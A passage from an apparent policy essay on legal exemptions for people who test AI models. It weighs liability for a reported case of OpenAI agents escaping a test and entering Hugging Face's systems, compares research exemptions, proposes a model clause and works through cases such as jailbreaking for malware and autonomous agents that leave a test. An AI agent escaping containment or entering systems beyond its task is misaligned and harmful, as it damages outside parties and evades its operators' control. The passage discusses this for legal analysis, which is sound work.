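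LASST also cites a California law in force since January. Defendants in a civil suit who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law therefore prevents OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense, but LASST must still show that OpenAI knew about the access. Because the law also covers people who use AI, an independent tester whose agent entered a stranger's system without being told to could not use that defense either.

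The suit may fail for an unrelated reason. LASST was not the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, so it has to show an injury of its own. The injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

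OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If other labs do face the same problem, that is a reason to investigate them too, and it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Should an exemption cover harm to strangers?

Existing exemptions offer little support for excusing tests that harm outsiders, since researchers are expected to avoid harm under the American copyright exemption, the Justice Department's charging policy and Portugal's law. These rules can override an owner's objection to testing partly because the owner needs to know about the flaw. That reasoning does not apply to OpenAI, which was measuring what its models could do, not looking for flaws in Hugging Face's systems on Hugging Face's behalf.

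There is a case for excusing careful testers from punishment, but not from paying compensation. A test environment can be designed to avoid harm and still fail unexpectedly, and prison would be a harsh response to an accident. But the organisation whose systems the agents entered still has to investigate and repair them, and the tester chose to run the experiment, decided how to contain it and could have insured against an escape.

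The strongest objection to holding testers liable is that one accident could bankrupt a university laboratory or a small firm, so only large companies would dare to test dangerous capabilities. That risk is a good reason to help small testers get insurance, but it doesn't justify making outsiders who never agreed to the test pay for the damage.

A rule that excused careful testers would require evidence that they had taken care. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a model's safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. A university researcher who has a model write and run an exploit should keep the same record. The record would help a tester much less if the tester had learned that agents had already escaped, then resumed the test without fixing the cause.

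## Which design of exemption would suit model testing?

Model testing needs two kinds of exemption, an open rule about conduct for people who send prompts to a hosted model and a licence for tests whose output is illegal to make or keep. No legislature has adopted this combination. The recommendation is an inference from how existing exemptions work, and the sample clause below is a proposal.

### Four exemptions compared

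Lawmakers and officials have chosen a different design in each of the four areas of law.

| Question | Copyright: US security-research exemption | Hacking: Portugal's research exemption | Imagery: Britain's power to authorise testers | Weapons: US biological-weapons law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Anyone who lawfully acquired the device or has the operator's permission | Anyone who meets the conditions | Only people whom ministers authorise; none known so far | Anyone with a peaceful purpose |
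| Which acts? | Circumvention for good-faith security research | Access and interception needed to find flaws, without the banned techniques | Testing whether technology can make prohibited material | Developing, acquiring or possessing biological agents |
| What must happen to harmful output? | No general rule; nobody may use or keep findings in a way that helps infringers | Keep data confidential; delete it within 10 days of the repair | Ministers can set conditions | No rule for text; agents must suit the purpose in type and quantity |
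| Must the tester disclose flaws? | No, but findings must primarily serve security or safety | Yes, immediately | Only if a condition requires it | No |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Usually the researcher, in a civil suit | Not known to fall on the accused | The Act does not say | Probably the prosecutor |
| Does it stop civil suits? | Only claims for circumvention | Not known to | No | No |
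| Does it stop account bans? | No | No | No | No |

The last row matters most to people who test hosted models, because losing their accounts is the obstacle they have documented best. Only the European code of practice addresses this problem, and only for evaluators the companies accept.

### Purpose, person or conduct

An exemption by purpose, like the one in American biological-weapons law, is the simplest to write, and it does not go out of date when methods change. But anyone can claim a good purpose. With pathogens, a court can at least check that claim against the type and amount of the agent.

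Prompts are less useful for telling testers from attackers, since both may type the same words. A whole session may reveal more, because a tester usually asks a question in many forms and grades the answers, while someone who wants a weapon would probably press one promising answer for practical detail. But this is a guess, and an attacker who knew what distinguished the two could imitate a tester.

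Licensing named people avoids the problem, because an intruder cannot invent a licence after being arrested. Testers also know beforehand that they are safe. The UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* defends this design for tests involving illegal imagery. It argues that the conditions will be technical and will have to change as AI does, and that ministers may need to punish an authorised tester who seriously breaches them. Ministers could also authorise staff in their own departments.

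Prior approval takes time and may be refused. CyberUp Campaign's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* (2021) records a suggestion that the police or intelligence agencies should clear researchers' plans. The campaign rejected it because the defence was meant for people who cannot get permission in time, and clearance would only replace one permission with another. A licence is also weak evidence of how its holder will behave. One person the campaign consulted remarked that "some criminals do have certificates, they just do crime in their spare time", and the Dutch volunteer who extorted companies fits that description.

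An exemption by conduct depends on what the tester did, so it can protect a self-taught researcher and exclude a certified one who steals data. But researchers may not find out until a trial whether a court considers their test proportionate. The CyberUp Campaign expects case law and prosecutors' guidance to make the boundaries clear over time. Guidance might do that fairly quickly, but case law probably won't because, as John Child acknowledged in his evidence to MPs (published by TheyWorkForYou), prosecutions are rare.

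### CyberUp's four principles

The campaign's framework for British hacking law shows how a conduct test could work. A defendant would have to satisfy all four principles:

- **Harm and benefit.** The likely benefits must outweigh the likely harms. An act that improves security and does little harm is defensible, while one that does harm for little benefit is not. If both are substantial, or both slight, the answer depends on the details.
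- **Proportionality.** The person must have taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk. It counts against them if a safer method would have achieved the same result.
- **Intent.** The person must have acted honestly and in good faith. Reporting the flaw, cooperating with those affected and making no personal profit are all evidence of this.
- **Competence.** The person must show that they knew what they were doing. Qualifications, professional membership, a research contract or a record of earlier work can help, but none is compulsory.

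Courts would judge the act by what the person could foresee at the time, so a careful researcher could keep the defence even if the test unexpectedly cost a company money. Finding something useful by luck might not protect a researcher who had been reckless.

Suppose an academic sends 5,000 prompts to a chatbot to measure how often a jailbreak produces malware. The benefit is a failure rate that the developer can try to reduce, and the harm is small if the malware never leaves a secure machine. Proportionality is harder to judge. Sending 5,000 prompts instead of 500 would cut the maximum margin of error from about 4.4 percentage points to about 1.4, at the 95% confidence level, and a court would have to decide whether the extra precision justified the extra load on the service. A written protocol and a prompt report would show good intent, and a university post would help to show competence.

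The framework fits hosted models badly in one respect, because it assumes that the researcher could not get permission, for instance because nobody could identify the system's owner or because asking would take too long. The owner of a hosted model is easy to identify and may refuse. CyberUp says researchers should ask unless they have reason to expect an unreasonable refusal, but it doesn't explain what they may do after such a refusal, which is the main question for independent AI testers.

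The intent principle also needs work. It treats the absence of personal profit as a sign of good faith, yet the competence principle credits people for taking part in bug bounties, which normally pay. It would be sensible to distinguish a reward the owner offers from money the researcher demands, but the framework leaves that to the courts.

The CyberUp Campaign wanted official guidance to set out the four principles, and a statutory duty on courts to consider that guidance. The amendment in its January 2026 submission contains no such duty, so a judge could apply the amendment's tests of crime prevention and public interest without considering the principles. In the submission, CyberUp also calls for protection from unjust civil suits, but the draft amendment provides only a defence to a criminal charge.

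Some people the CyberUp campaign consulted in 2021 thought the framework was too easy to abuse, and others thought it gave too little protection. CyberUp concluded that it had struck the right balance. The disagreement does not show this, because a framework can be too loose for some acts and too strict for others.

The campaign also declined to list acceptable techniques because it thought a list would become outdated. It later asked experts about particular acts. According to the CyberUp Campaign's *New Research*, they accepted active scanning and honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders, but rejected hacking back, flooding a service with traffic and breaking into critical infrastructure. A short list of forbidden acts seems a useful addition to general principles, since it gives testers some certainty without fixing the methods they may use.

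### Matching the design to the danger

The case for an open conduct rule is strongest for testing through prompts. The company can record every prompt and answer, and it can block any account it finds suspicious. Most answers harm nobody until someone acts on them. Attackers can already send the same prompts and are unlikely to wait for an exemption, so the rule would give them little new ability. It would let many people look for jailbreaks, which is valuable because the number of possible jailbreaks is practically unlimited.

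Deterring such people can itself create danger. Lawfare reports that some security researchers keep the flaws they find to themselves because they fear legal trouble. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the undisclosed flaws and for silence. The researcher reported refusing, but another researcher might accept.

Illegal sexual imagery is different because an impostor may want the image itself. By the time a court examined the impostor's conduct, the image would exist and might have spread. A licence lets officials check, before anyone makes the material, how it will be stored, who will handle it and how it will be destroyed. Fewer testers would qualify, but that is reasonable because every extra copy is a risk.

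Like an ordinary jailbreak, a model's answer about pathogens does harm only if someone uses it, but like an image, it can't be recalled once it leaks. It is probably better to keep the existing research exemptions and add a duty to store the answers securely than to require a licence to ask dangerous biology questions. Such a licence would be hard to enforce and would burden students and doctors who have nothing to do with testing.

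Licences favour large organisations. Critics of Britain's planned accreditation for security researchers called it "pay to play", according to The Record, and Jen Ellis warned that it would help big companies. Fees and the cost of secure storage could also give large organisations an advantage in imagery tests. If anyone who met published conditions had a right to a licence, officials could not choose only friendly testers. Universities and charities could share a licensed facility. Even so, a small group would find it harder to qualify than a large developer, and the public would depend on fewer sources of evidence.

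The British government objects that broad rules would give attackers cover. CyberUp's submission notes that Lord Vallance rejected a public-interest defence as science minister but had earlier recommended one as the government's chief scientific adviser. He evidently did not always consider the risk decisive. Conditions about reporting and harm would make false claims easier to disprove, though investigators would still have to spend time checking them. Any protection for accounts should also require prior registration, as in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal.

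### A model clause

The following clause puts the two designs together:

> **(1)** A person does not commit an offence of unauthorised access or circumvention by sending inputs, directly or through software the person controls, to an AI model that its provider offers to the public, if the person:
>
> - (a) acts mainly to find, measure or help correct a fault in the model's security, safety or fairness;
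> - (b) takes reasonable steps to avoid harm, and limits the test to what its purpose requires;
> - (c) keeps harmful output secure, and promptly reports any serious fault to the provider; and
> - (d) does not threaten to publish or misuse a finding to obtain money or another personal benefit.
>
> **(2)** Subsection (1) does not cover entering another person's account or data, deliberately impairing a service, or entering any other system without permission.
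>
> **(3)** If the person produces evidence that subsection (1) applies, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it does not. Subsection (1) is also a defence to a civil claim for unauthorised access, circumvention or breach of a term that forbids testing, if the person proves that it probably applies.
>
> **(4)** A provider may suspend an account while it checks a test, but must not close the account because of a test that meets subsection (1) and that the person registered with the provider beforehand.
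>
> **(5)** If making or possessing the output is itself an offence, only a person licensed by the regulator has a defence, and only for acts within the licence. The regulator must license any applicant who meets its published conditions on security, staff and the destruction of material.

In criminal cases, the tester's burden of proof is lighter than the one CyberUp proposed and follows the British terrorism law on collecting information. The lighter burden suits testing by prompt because the company normally has a full record of what the tester did, which investigators can obtain. A reversed burden would make more sense for someone who broke into a system that kept poor logs.

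The clause does not make competence a condition. A court could still consider a tester's experience when deciding whether the precautions were reasonable, but a beginner who sends harmless prompts should not need a record of earlier work. The condition about faults includes "fairness", so the clause also covers research on bias, which most security exemptions leave out.

### Six test cases

No court has applied this wording, so the results in all six cases are inferences.

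**An academic jailbreaker** registers a study with the company, sends prompts from an ordinary account and reports the results. The clause protects the academic from prosecution, a suit over the terms of service and loss of the account. Many academics will not register, however, and the company may close their accounts. If one of them opens a new account, subsection (1) appears to protect the new prompts even though the company has told the academic to stay away.

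That protection goes too far, because anyone with a plausible study could ignore every ban. Ending it as soon as the company objects would be no better, since the company could then stop any study it disliked. A reasonable compromise would require the academic to register the study and appeal the ban before returning. The clause is also no defence to fraud, so the academic would still risk liability for using a false name on the second account.

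**An unaffiliated hobbyist** tries jailbreaks at home and emails the company about one that works. The clause rightly treats the hobbyist like the academic. The hobbyist may have kept no notes, but the email should be enough evidence to make the prosecutor disprove the defence.

The answer is less clear if the hobbyist was mainly curious or wanted an amusing screenshot. Subsection (1) would not apply, and a company might argue that the hobbyist had broken the law. But ordinary jailbreaking is probably lawful in the United States without any exemption. The Register of Copyrights worried that granting an exemption would make everyone it didn't cover look like an offender. The clause needs a sentence saying that it does not make any other conduct unlawful.

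A hobbyist testing an image model may also get an illegal image from an innocent prompt. Subsection (5) gives no defence without a licence. British law may still protect the hobbyist from a charge of making the image, because making must be deliberate. However, the clause does not specify how long anyone may keep such an image in order to report it.

A child-safety charity that wants to test whether a hosted model will make abuse images could apply for a licence under subsection (5). If it met the conditions, its staff could run the test and store the results.

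The clause makes a serious mistake by licensing only the charity, because the images would appear on the company's servers. If the charity had registered the test, subsection (4) might forbid the company to close the account, forcing it to choose between breaking that rule and helping to make illegal images. The licence should also cover the company, and the test should require the company's consent. If the servers were in the United States, a British licence would protect neither the charity nor the company from federal law.

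A biology evaluation lab asks a model for help with a pathogen and has experts grade the answers. Subsection (1) covers the prompts, and registration protects the lab's account from a ban under the company's rules on weapons. But useful answers could be illegal to possess in Britain without a reasonable excuse, and subsection (5) gives a defence for illegal output only to licensed people. Read literally, it would wrongly remove the defence for academic research that British law already provides. The licence rule should apply only to listed sexual material, and the clause should preserve every existing defence.

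A general description of the model's answers should be enough to meet the reporting duty, because a lab that sends the full answers to a provider in another country may be exporting controlled know-how. The clause covers only inputs to a model, so it would not protect experiments with real pathogens.

A tester finds a jailbreak that reliably produces malware and threatens to publish it unless the company pays. Condition (d) removes the tester's protection, even though the flaw is real and the company needs to know about it. A tester who reports the flaw and asks whether the company offers a reward keeps the protection, as does one who plans to publish after a fixed period whether or not the company pays.

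The clause leaves unclear whether a threat makes earlier prompts unlawful if the person tested in good faith and thought of the threat a week later. CyberUp would judge the prompts by the person's intent when sending them and treat the later threat as evidence of that intent. That seems fairer, and the person could still be prosecuted for extortion, which is a separate crime.

Security firms increasingly want to use automated agents that can spend a night inventing jailbreaks and trying them on a chatbot. One commentator quoted by Computer Weekly said that Parliament never designed the 1990 Act for vulnerability research "at machine speed". Unlike the planned British defence, the clause does not require anyone to test in person, so it covers an agent that stays within a defined test.

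It is unclear how long an agent remains "under the person's control" once it starts choosing its own methods. A sensible reading would require the operator to set limits, watch for breaches of those limits and be able to stop the agent. The duty to report promptly may also be impractical if the agent finds hundreds of faults overnight, unless the operator can group them into one report.

If the agent leaves the chatbot and enters another company's system, subsection (2) removes the exemption for that entry. But it does not create liability, and most hacking offences require an intention that the operator may not have had, so the other company could be left to pay for the repairs. A further subsection should make the operator pay, even if the operator took care. Child suggested to MPs that a defence for researchers could come with an offence for businesses that fail to make sure their staff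 use the defence responsibly. Extending that offence to cover agents would give companies a reason to supervise them.
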